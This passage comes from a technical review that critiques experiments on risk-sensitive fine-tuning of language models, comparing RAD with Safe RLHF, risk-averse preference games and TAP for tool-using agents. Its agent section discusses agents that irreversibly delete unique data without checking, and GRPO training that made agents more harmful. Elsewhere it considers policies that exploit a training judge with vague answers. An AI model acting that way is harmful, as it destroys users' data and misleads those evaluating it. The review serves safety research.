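| DPO | 44.7% |
| TDPO, second version | 52.2% |
| TDPO, first version | 53.0% |
| Risk-aware DPO, first version | 53.9% |
| Risk-aware DPO, second version | 55.7% |

This test is independent of the trained reward and appears to show a gain in average quality, but its judge was probably unreliable. It is hard to believe that Pythia models with no more than 2.8 billion parameters wrote better responses than a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 more than half the time. The judge was an open 12-billion-parameter model, also from the Pythia family, and it probably couldn't tell good responses from bad ones well enough, or it favoured text like its own. A difference of 3.5 points between two methods therefore doesn't mean much on this test.

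Selection may also have inflated Risk-aware DPO's win rate. Its second version had 28 settings (four weights, each with four CVaR and three entropic levels), while TDPO's second version had four and DPO had one. If the win rate comes from the best of the 28, some of the advantage is luck. The results don't identify the setting used.

*RL's Razor* found that drift predicts forgetting, so less drift should help a model keep its earlier abilities. But Zhang and colleagues ran no benchmark of reasoning, mathematics or knowledge before and after training, although this is the test the method was designed for. Their results are consistent with no loss of general ability, or even a gain, but don't establish either.

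### From a limit on average harm to the whole distribution

For developers who are worried about harmful content, Zhang and colleagues recommend building risk aversion into Safe RLHF. This method, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, trains two models on human judgements: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It then maximises

average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d.

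In practice, it maximises reward − m × (cost − d) and adjusts the multiplier m during training to balance the reward against the cost limit d.

A limit on the average lets mild responses make up for severe ones. Chaudhary and colleagues raised this objection when they introduced RA-RLHF. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) respond by comparing the full range of costs with that of the starting model. They call their method RAD, for risk-sensitive alignment via dominance.

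The new model dominates the other if, when each model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the new model's cost is no higher at any position. This condition either holds or fails, which makes it awkward to train on, so RAD uses a softer one. It averages the reduction in cost over all positions, counting zero wherever the cost did not fall, and requires that average to reach a target, set at 10 in the experiments.

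The softer condition is weaker than dominance, although Chittepu and colleagues describe it as enforcing dominance. Suppose all ten of the starting model's responses have a cost of 0, and the new model has nine at −12 and one at 50. The nine reductions average 9 × 12/10 = 10.8 over the ten positions, so the condition holds even though the worst response is far worse. The average cost is only −5.8, so Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 would have rejected this model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the condition guarantees the full reduction in risk only if the cost does not increase at any position, and they say that such increases typically approach zero as training converges.

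Giving more weight to the high-cost positions reduces the problem. With all the weight on the worst tenth, which corresponds to CVaR at 0.1, the model in this example fails because its only response in that range got worse. Equal weights correspond to the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues also tried four weightings that rise smoothly towards the worst costs (linear, power, exponential and one from insurance pricing named after Shaun Wang). A fifth, value at risk (VaR), concentrates on costs near the 90th percentile.

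To train on this condition, RAD estimates the cost at a series of positions from sampled responses. Each response then gets its reward plus a bonus for every position whose cost is at least as high as its own, so safer responses get more bonuses. The size of each bonus depends on how much lowering the cost at that position would help meet the condition. Small changes in the samples can make this quantity jump, so RAD smooths it with a technique from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

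### Helpfulness and harm against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, separately with RAD and Safe RLHF. Both methods used the same starting model, KL coefficient, and reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they set Safe RLHF's cost limit to −10 to match RAD's target. On BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model classified 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF training.

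| RAD weighting | Safe responses | Average cost saved | Weighted cost saved | Reward against Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | similar | −1.8 |
| Wang | 96% | 5.7 ± 5.0 | 27.9 ± 15.0 | similar | −0.8 |
| Power | 96% | −3.5 ± 6.3 | 9.5 ± 8.7 | similar | +9.7 |
| Exponential | 96% | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 22.2 ± 10.0 | similar | +8.1 |
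| Linear | 94% | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | lower | +5.3 |
| CVaR | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 56.6 ± 10.4 | lower | +3.7 |
| VaR | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | lower | +7.8 |

(All columns after the first number compare RAD with Safe RLHF. Positive savings mean less harm than Safe RLHF. For scale, Safe RLHF's own saving in average cost over the starting model is 138.5. The weighted column uses each row's own weighting, so its rows aren't comparable with each other. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.)

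In the CVaR row, training on the worst tenth of costs reduced harm in that tenth and raised the share of safe responses from 93% to 97%, but average cost and average helpfulness both got worse. The rise in average cost reversed about 9% of the reduction achieved by Safe RLHF, well outside the variation between runs. Theory predicts this for CVaR, which doesn't reward lowering the cost of a response that is already harmless. A user may not care about that part of the loss, but the drop in helpfulness is more of a concern.

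Chittepu and colleagues describe all three variants with lower reward as "more risk-averse at the expense of helpfulness". That description fits CVaR but not VaR or the linear weighting. VaR produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF and a much higher average cost, and neither VaR nor the linear weighting reduced even the harm measure it was trained on. The linear weighting is also milder than the power and exponential ones, which kept their helpfulness. The losses in these two variants look like the result of poor optimisation rather than risk aversion, and with only three runs, they could also easily be due to chance.

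The Wang, power and exponential weightings are the best evidence in this experiment that risk-sensitive fine-tuning does not lower average performance. Each produced about 96% safe responses, with reward similar to Safe RLHF's and an average cost that differed from Safe RLHF's by no more than the noise. The Wang and exponential variants also clearly reduced the weighted harm they were trained on.

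The methods used different training algorithms, which complicates the comparison. Safe RLHF used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict future reward, while RAD used a simpler one that compares two responses to the same prompt. RAD's equal-weight variant helps isolate the effect of the algorithm, because its condition is the same as a limit on average cost whenever no position gets worse. This variant scored about the same as Safe RLHF throughout, so the change of algorithm probably made little difference on average. However, its results varied a lot between runs (the share of safe responses had a standard deviation of 5 points).

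The other complication is that Safe RLHF ran with only one limit. A stricter limit on the average, such as −12, might also have produced 96% safe responses, and they could have been more or less helpful than RAD's. Plotting helpfulness against the share of safe responses for several limits would show whether emphasising the tail improves safety at the same level of helpfulness or just has the same effect as a stricter limit.

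Chittepu and colleagues did use an outside check for harm. They gave the models adversarial prompts from HarmBench, which was not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini choose the less harmful of two responses. The power weighting beat Safe RLHF in 30.4% of comparisons and lost in 20.7%, with the rest tied, and this gap is large compared with the variation between runs. The exponential weighting did nearly as well. CVaR won 28.6% and lost 24.9%, a difference well within the noise, and the Wang and equal weightings lost slightly more often than they won.

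Helpfulness had no such check, because it was scored only by the reward model used in training. "Parity in helpfulness" therefore means that the methods did about equally well on the score both were trained to maximise. If RAD had pushed the model towards vague answers that the reward model scores highly, the win rates wouldn't show it. HarmBench wouldn't either, since a model that refuses every request would do very well there. A test on ordinary, harmless requests, with a judge that neither method had trained against, would have shown whether the extra safety made the model's answers less useful.

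## The preference-game experiment that reported no tax

RA-RLHF and RAD score each response on its own, whereas Horwitz and colleagues compare responses in pairs. In their fairest comparison, judges preferred the risk-averse and ordinary models' responses about equally often, which supports their claim of no performance tax. But the largest gains on hard prompts come from a less fair comparison, in which the risk-averse models trained against eight sampled rival responses per response and the ordinary models trained against one.

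### Preferences as a game

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose judges prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No three scores fit, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that human feedback can contain such cycles and describes a game between two policies as a way to handle them.

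Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response to the other player's. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy picks A, B and C equally often. Against that policy, each response wins (50% + 70% + 30%)/3 = 50% of the time, so no mixture of the three can beat it. The judge can be a person or a trained preference model. Horwitz and colleagues used a trained model, whose mistakes can affect the policy.

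With a KL penalty of weight β, the equilibrium policy satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(win rate of y against π / β).

The policy π appears on both sides because it is also the opponent.

### Risk over the opponent's responses

A risk-sensitive preference game replaces the win rate in that formula with a risk measure over the opponent's responses. Suppose one response has a 70% chance of beating each of eight opposing responses. Another has a 90% chance against six of them and a 10% chance against the other two. Both average 70%, so ordinary training treats them alike. CVaR at 0.25 averages the worst two match-ups, which gives 70% for the first response and 10% for the second. Entropic risk with λ = 10 gives 70% and 24%. With β = 0.1, the entropic-risk gap multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by about 100, compared with the starting model.

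The judge estimates how likely each of two responses to a prompt is to beat each sampled opponent. The method combines each response's estimates into one risk-adjusted value. It then trains the model so that the difference between the two responses' log probabilities, measured relative to the starting model, moves towards the difference between their values divided by β. This is the IPO loss with a target margin that depends on the judge's estimates.

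Training two language models as opponents would take a lot of compute. In the ordinary game, both players choose from the same responses and have the same judge. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) proves that the two players' equilibrium policies therefore coincide, so one model can train against copies of itself.

Horwitz and colleagues prove that one model is still enough under risk aversion if both players use the same risk measure. Risk aversion seems to break the symmetry between the players because ordinary win rates add up to 1, but their risk-adjusted values may not. For example, if a match is equally likely to go either way, both players have a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5. If player two's payoff is minus player one's win probability, it equals player two's own win probability minus 1. Subtracting 1 from every outcome lowers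 CVaR and entropic risk by exactly 1, so it doesn't change which responses player two should favour. Both players therefore face the same choice, and when the equilibrium is unique they must play the same policy.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that the changing opponent in self-play may require a strong KL penalty. Sampling opponents from the policy also limits which opponents it trains against. If the policy produces a certain kind of response 1% of the time, a batch of eight opponents has only about an 8% chance of including one, no matter how often that kind of response beats others. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that training should include opponents that expose parts of the game the policy has learned poorly.

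### A preference game with a tax

A performance tax can arise even in self-play, where the opponent adapts too. For example, if the cycle of A, B and C is joined by a fourth response, D, that wins 48% of the time against each of them, ordinary training leaves D out because it wins less than half of its matches against the equilibrium policy.

Now suppose both players maximise CVaR at 0.25, with no KL penalty. A, B and C each lose 70% of the time to one other response, while D wins at least 48% of the time against any response. At the new equilibrium, the policy picks D 11 times out of 12 and otherwise picks A, B and C equally often. It wins 48.2% of its matches against the ordinary equilibrium policy, so the tax is 1.8 points. But D wins 48% of the time against the worst quarter of that opponent's responses, compared with 30% for A, B or C.

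The policy doesn't switch to D completely, because an opponent that always chose D would be perfectly predictable, and A would beat it 52% of the time at no risk. In self-play, risk aversion can make the policy, and therefore its opponent, more predictable, which reduces the effect of the risk measure.

### Models, data and tests

The main text identifies the starting model only by citing the Llama 2 paper, but the appendix describes it as Gemma-2 2B-IT, an open model with 2 billion parameters, further trained on a cleaned version of the Alpaca instruction data. The appendix is probably right, since it is more specific. Horwitz and colleagues trained added parameters (a technique called LoRA) for ten passes through the data.

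The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two responses is more helpful and how harmful each one is, with three levels of severity. The judge was a classifier trained on general preferences and the dataset's safety labels. A separate model, used only in testing, scored harm.

For the tests, each trained model wrote four responses per prompt and faced eight opponents. Five were the starting model at different temperatures, which set how random its sampling is. The others were two Qwen models and SmolLM2, all open chat models. There were four sets of test prompts, none used in training:

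- 100 random prompts
- 100 "conflict" prompts, where the preference and safety labels disagree
- 100 prompts with the most severe safety violations
- 136 prompts with the mildest violations.

Horwitz and colleagues report three win rates. The preference win rate is the judge's estimate that the model's response is better. The safety win rate is how often the response is less harmful. The combined win rate counts a win only if the response is both preferred and safer, so two equal models would each score 25%, not 50%, if preference and safety were unrelated.

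The tail in these tests differs from the tail in training. Training targets the opponents against which a response does worst. The tests pool the eight opponents for each prompt and then average over the worst prompts. The training objective doesn't directly target those prompts, so any improvement on them is a real finding that the method didn't guarantee.

### Results at the main settings

The two main risk-averse models used entropic risk with λ = 10 and CVaR with α = 0.25, neither of which is a mild setting. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the upper limit on the tax for entropic risk, λ × range²/8, is 1.25, which is more than the whole range. The experiment could therefore have found a tax, whereas at λ = 0.1 the limit would be 0.0125 and a finding of no tax would be nearly guaranteed.

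On random prompts, both models matched or exceeded the ordinary model on all three win rates against every opponent. Their safety win rates were 1 to 3 points higher, with no loss in preference win rate. The entropic model's combined win rate was 82.2% against the starting model and 99.2% against what the paper calls the strongest temperature variant. That variant is probably the one with the highest temperature, which the appendix lists as an easy opponent.

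The entropic model also had the highest CVaR at 0.25 on three of the four prompt sets, with an average rank of 1.2 ± 0.4. The CVaR model's average rank was 2.5 ± 0.5. These ranks imply that the CVaR model never came first, so a third model had the highest CVaR on the remaining set.

The most striking figures are the combined win rates on the worst 12.5% of prompts:

| Training | Random | Conflict | Most severe | Mildest |
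|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one opponent | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Entropic, λ = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |

(All figures are percentages.)

The entropic model outperforms the ordinary model on every set. The CVaR model outperforms it on the random and conflict prompts but is slightly behind on both severity sets.

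The entropic model's 10-point lead on random prompts is uncertain because it is measured on the worst 12.5% of 100 prompts, or about 12 prompts. The main text describes the two models' spreads as standard deviations across runs, while the appendix mentions 95% intervals from resampling. Under either description, combining the spreads as if they were independent gives 15.5 points, which is more than the lead. The models answered the same prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more precise, but the table doesn't provide one.

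The risk-averse models also gave more consistent responses. The variance in win rate between responses to the same prompt was about three to five times lower than for the starting model and EGPO, an earlier preference-game method. It was also lower than for ordinary models trained with eight opponents.

Part of the gap from the weaker models may reflect higher win rates. A model that wins 95% of the time has a win-or-lose variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, compared with 0.21 for one that wins 70% of the time. This explanation is less plausible for the ordinary eight-opponent models, whose win rates were similar. Horwitz and colleagues describe the risk-averse outputs as "more deterministic", but the measure shows consistent quality rather than similar text, since two different responses can have the same win rate.

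Two variants that Horwitz and colleagues label group DRO did better than ordinary training on the severity sets but were less consistent than the risk-averse game models. This is weak evidence against group DRO. The plain variant gives the four severity groups fixed weights in the ratio 1:2:4:8, so the most harmful group always has 53% of the weight. The method of Sagawa and colleagues instead raises the weight of whichever group currently has higher loss. The second variant, which applies CVaR at 0.25 across the groups, is closer to group DRO because it trains on the worst group if all four have equal weight.

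### Eight opponents against one

The risk-averse and ordinary models in the tables differ in the number of opponents sampled for each response, as well as in their training objective. The ordinary models used one opponent, whereas the appendix lists eight for the risk-averse models. Risk-averse training needs several because, with only one sampled opponent, CVaR and entropic risk both equal the win probability against that opponent.

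More opponents should help an ordinary model too. Averaging over eight independent opponents reduces the sampling error in each estimated win rate by a factor of about 2.8, but requires eight times as many judge comparisons. A fair test of risk aversion would give the ordinary model the same eight opponents and average the results.

Horwitz and colleagues did train such models, and in the appendix they compare them with the risk-averse ones, describing the two kinds as "largely indistinguishable" on random prompts. Both did much better than the starting model and EGPO on safety and combined wins. The 10-point gain in the table may therefore come mostly from training with more opponents. The improvement over EGPO is even weaker evidence about the effect of risk aversion, because the EGPO model in the tables was downloaded from its developers and scores only 4.8% on the worst random prompts.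 When Horwitz and colleagues retrained EGPO in their own set-up with one opponent, it scored 27.9%.

Horwitz and colleagues expected risk aversion to matter least on random prompts and more on the harder sets. In the table, though, the entropic model's lead is largest on random prompts (10.0 points) and falls to 6.5 on conflict prompts, 3.7 on the most severe and 2.8 on the mildest. Extra opponents could produce this pattern if random prompts left the most room for improvement, as their low baseline suggests.

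The appendix does report a benefit from risk aversion when the risk-averse and ordinary models are both trained with eight opponents. The risk-averse models begin to pull ahead on conflict prompts and are clearly ahead on the most severe ones. This is the paper's best evidence that risk aversion itself improves tail performance, but it is hard to reconcile with the table, where the CVaR model's tail score on the most severe prompts is 0.7 points below that of the ordinary one-opponent model. If the CVaR model also clearly beats the ordinary eight-opponent model on those prompts, then the extra opponents must have made ordinary training worse there, which is possible but needs explaining.

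The sampling of training examples could also favour the risk-averse models on harmful prompts. According to the appendix, all risk-trained methods used a sampler that put at least four examples from each severity group in every batch, and the group sampler differed between methods. In the paper's illustrative data mix, the most harmful group makes up 5% of examples, or about three in a batch of 64. Raising that to four or more is a small change, but over thousands of updates it trains the model more on the prompts with the clearest benefit in the appendix. Ordinary training with the same sampler would separate the effect of the sampler from that of the risk-averse objective.

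### The average and the CVaR-to-mean ratio

With eight opponents on both sides, the preference win rates are close on all four prompt sets. This is good evidence against a large tax on that measure, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If win rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 2.5 points. Comparing models on the same prompts reduces the error in their difference, but a tax or a safety gain of a point or two could still go unnoticed.

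Easy opponents make a tax harder to detect. Every method beat the two highest-temperature variants on nearly every prompt. If a risk-averse model scored 2 points lower against each of the other six opponents and the same against these two, its average over all eight would fall by only 1.5 points.

If the appendix is right, risk aversion may have lowered the average safety and combined win rates. It says that the ordinary eight-opponent models and group DRO had the largest drops from average to tail on random prompts, and that they "also achieve the highest means". But the main text says that the risk-averse models matched or exceeded the ordinary one against every opponent. Both statements can be true only if the averages were nearly equal. The two accounts contradict each other on group DRO, because the main text puts it a few points below the risk-averse game models against every opponent,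 which would also put its average below theirs.

Horwitz and colleagues then compare the models by what they call the robustness ratio, which divides the CVaR over prompts by the mean and expresses the result as a percentage. They prefer it to the absolute drop because a model with a higher mean has further to fall. But the ratio can favour a model that is worse on both measures:

| | Mean win rate | CVaR | Drop | CVaR-to-mean ratio |
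|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 48% | 32 points | 60% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 42% | 18 points | 70% |

Model 1 wins more often on average and on the worst prompts, yet Model 2 has the smaller drop and the better ratio. A model that won 10% of the time on every prompt would have a perfect ratio. The ratio measures how evenly a model performs across prompts, so it can't show that the average stayed the same.

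For the one-opponent comparison, the published figures are enough to show which model had the higher average. On random prompts at α = 0.25, the ratio of CVaR to mean is 55.6% for the ordinary model and 61.9% for the entropic one, and the entropic model's CVaR is 6.6 points higher. If the ordinary model's mean was 70%, its CVaR was 0.556 × 70 = 38.9%. The entropic model's CVaR was then 38.9 + 6.6 = 45.5%, and its mean was 45.5/0.619 = 73.5%. The entropic model's mean is higher whatever the ordinary model's mean was, and the same is true on the other three prompt sets.

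The entropic model's high ratio did not come with a lower average in this comparison, since its average combined win rate was higher than the ordinary one-opponent model's. But it also trained with eight times as many opponents, so we can't tell from this gain how risk aversion affected the average.

### Drift, the judge and general ability

The risk-averse models also moved slightly further from the starting model than their ordinary counterparts. Horwitz and colleagues conclude from the training curves that the results differ because of what each method optimises, not how well it optimises it. The curves show stable training for all the methods, but a risk-averse model may still score higher because it moved further, and an ordinary model with a smaller β could have done the same.

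A direct match between the two would help to settle this. The ordinary equilibrium policy is the one that no rival can beat once the comparison includes both players' KL penalties. A risk-averse policy can therefore win at most

50% + β × (its KL divergence − the ordinary policy's KL divergence)

of its matches against the ordinary equilibrium policy. With β = 0.1 and an extra divergence of 0.2, the limit is 52%. A win rate below 50% would reveal a tax on preference, and one above the limit would show that ordinary training had not reached its equilibrium. The appendix lists eight test opponents, and none of them is another model from the experiment.

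The preference and combined win rates also rely on the judge used in training, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would score well on both. The harm model is a better check because it wasn't used in training, and the higher safety win rates suggest that the gains don't come only from exploiting the judge. But the harm model doesn't measure usefulness, so a model that gave vague, inoffensive answers might score well on it. A judge trained partly on safety labels might rate such answers highly too.

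Horwitz and colleagues report only tests of preference and safety, and none of general abilities such as mathematics, factual knowledge or following detailed instructions. Their "no performance tax" therefore means no measured loss in win rate on prompts from a safety dataset. Greater drift from the starting model is a reason to check general ability, because *RL's Razor* found that such drift predicts forgetting.

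### The argument from consistency

Horwitz and colleagues report that the same risk-averse models stay ahead across four prompt sets and four summaries of performance: CVaR at two depths, the CVaR-to-mean ratio and average rank. This is their answer to the objection that a risk-averse model might do well only on one kind of hard prompt or one convenient measure. They consider this consistency the key evidence for their claim, and describe the risk-averse methods as "Pareto-dominant", meaning at least as good on every measure and better on some.

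This is a reasonable answer to that objection for the entropic model, which beats the ordinary one-opponent model on all four sets in the table. A model that had learned to handle only one type of harmful request probably wouldn't. Horwitz and colleagues also break the results down by type of harm and find higher CVaR-to-mean ratios in most categories. Those results are much less certain because the most severe set has only 100 prompts across 17 categories. That is about six prompts per category if each prompt belongs to only one, so the worst quarter of a category is one or two prompts.

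The CVaR model is less consistent. On the worst quarter of prompts, it beats the ordinary one-opponent model by 6.3 points on random prompts, 1.7 on conflict prompts and 0.4 on the most severe, but trails it by 0.3 on the mildest. That looks like a gain on random prompts and little change elsewhere.

Consistency also can't rule out the other explanations. If training with eight opponents makes a model better in general, it should improve results on every prompt set and every summary. The four summaries all come from the same win rates, which depend on the same judge, so their agreement adds little independent evidence, and a flaw in the judge could raise all four.

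Neither an independent replication nor a revised version with the missing comparison appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (September 2026) cites the paper among earlier work. Horwitz and colleagues have released their code, and each model trained on a single GPU, so it should take little work or compute to add the ordinary eight-opponent models to the tables, with the same sampler and several training runs each.

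## Experiments with tool-using agents and rare hazards

An agent's mistakes take effect as soon as it makes the tool call, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. Dong and colleagues designed TAP for agents that carry out harmless requests in an environment that occasionally contains a hidden hazard. Of all the experiments on language models, theirs should be the most likely to show a loss of average performance, because they chose tasks where the behaviour that works best on average differs from the behaviour that works best in the worst cases. TAP reduced harm on every model and benchmark they tried. Compared with GRPO, it changed task completion by anywhere from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 10.

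### Harmless requests with a hidden hazard

In one task, a company asks the agent to retire three old pricing tables. The agent can delete all three with one tool call and close the ticket with a second. This does no harm in 90% of episodes, but in the other 10% the tables contain 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else, and deleting them is irreversible. The agent could discover this by making one extra call before deleting the tables.

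The agent earns 1 for finishing and loses 0.05 for each call and 0.20 for a check. If it destroys the prices, it earns −0.7 in total. Acting directly earns either 0.9 or −0.7 and averages 0.74. Checking first earns 0.65, or 0.55 if the agent needs two more calls to save the prices, and averages 0.64. But checking first has a higher CVaR at 0.25, 0.61 compared with 0.26 for acting directly.

Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a benchmark of 1,295 tasks like this one, 377 of them for testing. They kept a task only if acting directly earned 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe strategy, and if the safe strategy's CVaR at 0.25 was at least 0.25 higher. An agent that learns to avoid every hazard must therefore give up some average reward. Hazards occur in 12.4% of episodes on average. For all models but one, every request also ends with an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible.

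The experiments use two existing benchmarks, adapted to the same pattern. CAPE-Bench has pairs of tasks that differ only in a hidden fact, such as who owns a file, that determines whether the requested action breaks the rules. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer may withdraw a request when the agent asks for confirmation. In both benchmarks, the hazard rate is 10%, and the penalty for checking is set so that acting directly earns 0.10 more on average than checking first.

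The CAPE-Bench results cover only task templates on which the model already checked, and already avoided harm, at least 5% of the time. That left 4 of 16 templates for Qwen3-8B and 7 each for OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-4B. OLMo and Gemma also had preliminary fine-tuning on Qwen's successful episodes. The experiment therefore tests only whether TAP can strengthen an existing habit of checking.

### How TAP weights the worst attempts

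For each request, TAP does the following:

1. Run the agent 32 times and record the rewards.
2. Subtract the group's mean reward from each one and divide by the group's standard deviation. Call the result z.
3. Give each attempt a weight proportional to exp(−2z), with the weights summing to 1.
4. Score each attempt as 1 − 32 × its weight. Make the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

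GRPO uses z itself as the score. The 2 in TAP's formula is the entropic risk parameter λ, applied to rescaled rewards. Dong and colleagues used this value throughout without tuning it.

The earlier example of ten attempts shows the difference:

| Attempts | Reward | GRPO score | TAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight act directly without harm | 1 | +0.38 each | +0.99 each |
| One checks first | 0.8 | −0.07 | +0.97 |
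| One acts directly and causes harm | −0.5 | −2.97 | −8.87 |

TAP still scores a shortcut that happens to cause no harm slightly above a check. But the agent can't tell in advance which shortcuts will cause harm, so the scores of all nine direct attempts affect how likely it is to act directly. They add up to +0.07 under GRPO, which makes acting directly slightly more likely, and −0.97 under TAP, which makes it less likely.

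The same weighting can discourage checking when no attempt in the group causes harm. Suppose 31 attempts act directly and earn 1, and one checks and earns 0.8. The check is the worst attempt, and rescaling magnifies the small gap, so it scores −31 under TAP, compared with −5.6 under GRPO. In a group with a harmful attempt, TAP gives the check only about +1. In this simple case, TAP therefore encourages checking overall only if more than 31 in every 32 groups include a harmful attempt.

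If hazards occur in 12.4% of episodes and acting directly always triggers them, about one such group in 60 is free of harm. At 6%, the lowest rate on SafeTask, one group in seven is free of harm, and at 1% nearly three in four are. Attempts that fail the task reduce the problem, because they rank below the check and receive most of the negative score. For very rare hazards, though, developers would probably have to make the hazard more common in training. Dong and colleagues raised the hazard rate to 40% during training on CAPE-Bench and τ-bench, and reweighted the episodes to correct for the increase.

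### Harm and completed tasks

Each cell below gives the harm rate in hazardous episodes first and the completion rate in hazard-free episodes second, in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | GRPO with a harm constraint | TAP | Completion, TAP minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6 / 96.7 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 99.1 / 99.4 | 66.5 / 99.0 | −0.7 |
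| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8 / 88.2 | 99.3 / 98.9 | 97.2 / 97.8 | 81.6 / 94.1 | −4.8 |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9 / 95.9 | 99.0 / 99.5 | 96.8 / 95.8 | 56.9 / 94.8 | −4.7 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2 / 64.8 | 86.3 / 85.9 | 91.4 / 95.3 | 0.0 / 94.9 | +9.0 |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 / 66.3 | 86.1 / 84.6 | 71.5 / 83.4 | 27.9 / 74.6 | −10.0 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6 / 85.0 | 98.6 / 98.7 | 67.6 / 98.6 | 25.4 / 96.1 | −2.6 |

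GRPO made every model more harmful than it was before reinforcement learning, and TAP made every model less harmful. TAP's effect was small for OLMo on SafeTask, where the harm rate fell by 3.2 points, less than two standard errors even if the roughly 750 hazardous test episodes were independent. Prompting the original model to check before changing data did slightly better (80.0%), though that model completed only 86.9% of hazard-free tasks.

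TAP's largest gain in completion, 9 points over ordinary GRPO for Qwen on CAPE-Bench, is probably due to a weak baseline. GRPO with a harm constraint also maximises average reward, and it reached 95.3% completion, 0.4 points higher than TAP. Ordinary GRPO could presumably have done about as well with more training or a luckier run.

The 10-point loss for OLMo on CAPE-Bench is harder to dismiss. Both versions of GRPO completed over 83% of tasks, and the gap is more than three times the sampling error if the episodes are independent. Before training, OLMo completed only two thirds of these tasks, so it had more to learn about the tasks themselves. TAP may teach this more slowly, because a harmful attempt receives most of the negative signal, leaving less for ordinary failures. Training lasted only 20 steps, and a longer run would show whether the gap closes. Every result in the table comes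 from a single training run, except TAP's result on SafeTask with Qwen, which averages three runs.

Completion excludes the hazardous episodes, where TAP should do better. An overall success rate could count episodes where the agent either finishes a hazard-free task or avoids harm in a hazardous one. At each benchmark's own hazard rate, TAP beats GRPO on this measure by 1 to 17 points for Qwen and Gemma, but trails it for OLMo by 2.0 points on SafeTask and 3.2 on CAPE-Bench. Under this measure, destroying a database is no worse than leaving a task unfinished, so most users would give more weight to TAP's advantage in hazardous episodes.

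Neither measure includes the reward lost by checking. On CAPE-Bench, Qwen learned to ask for permission in almost every episode, so it probably gave up close to the 0.10 of average reward that the benchmark's design implies. Dong and colleagues don't report the trained agents' average reward, which theory predicts will be lower. The loss could matter to a user who has to answer the requests for permission.

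Even after TAP training, the agents did damage in 57% to 82% of hazardous episodes on SafeTask. Qwen seems to have learned to check on some tasks and not on others. Over 16 runs of each task, it caused harm at least once on 59.8% of tasks, compared with 87.0% after GRPO. That is close to the roughly 58% expected if it had avoided every hazard on a third of the tasks and none on the rest. Avoiding a third of the hazards on every task would have given about 75%. In five of the paper's ten example tasks, it met 14 hazards and caused harm every time.

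Dong and colleagues tried τ-bench only with Qwen. Harm fell from 51.2% before training to 3.1% with TAP, but rose to 55.2% with GRPO. Task completion rose from 16.3% before training to 20.0% with TAP, and fell to 13.7% with GRPO. TAP appears to have made the agent more robust while improving its average performance. However, GRPO made the agent worse at completing the tasks it was trained on, so the comparison shows that TAP beat an unsuccessful GRPO run and gives little evidence of how it would compare with a successful one.

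### What rescaling contributes

The rescaling in step 2 is meant to stop risk aversion from fading as a policy settles and its rewards become more alike. Without rescaling, when two attempts are one standard deviation apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, the worse attempt gets exp(2 × 0.5) = 2.7 times the weight of the better one. When the standard deviation is 0.05, it gets only 1.1 times the weight, so training is almost the same as GRPO. With rescaling, the ratio for two such attempts is always exp(2), or 7.4.

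Dong and colleagues tested TAP without rescaling on SafeTask, along with GRPO runs that multiplied every negative reward by 4 or 8 (harm first, completion second, in percent):

| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 66.5 / 99.0 | 81.6 / 94.1 | 56.9 / 94.8 |
| TAP without rescaling | 71.9 / 99.0 | 90.8 / 96.9 | 99.6 / 99.8 |
| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6 / 99.5 | 98.0 / 98.3 | 99.3 / 99.1 |
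| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3 / 99.4 | 94.8 / 96.8 | 95.9 / 96.0 |

Removing the rescaling made little difference for Qwen. It made OLMo and Gemma more harmful than they were before reinforcement learning, but raised their task completion by 2.8 and 5.0 points, respectively. For these two models, the rescaling protects against hazards but lowers task completion.

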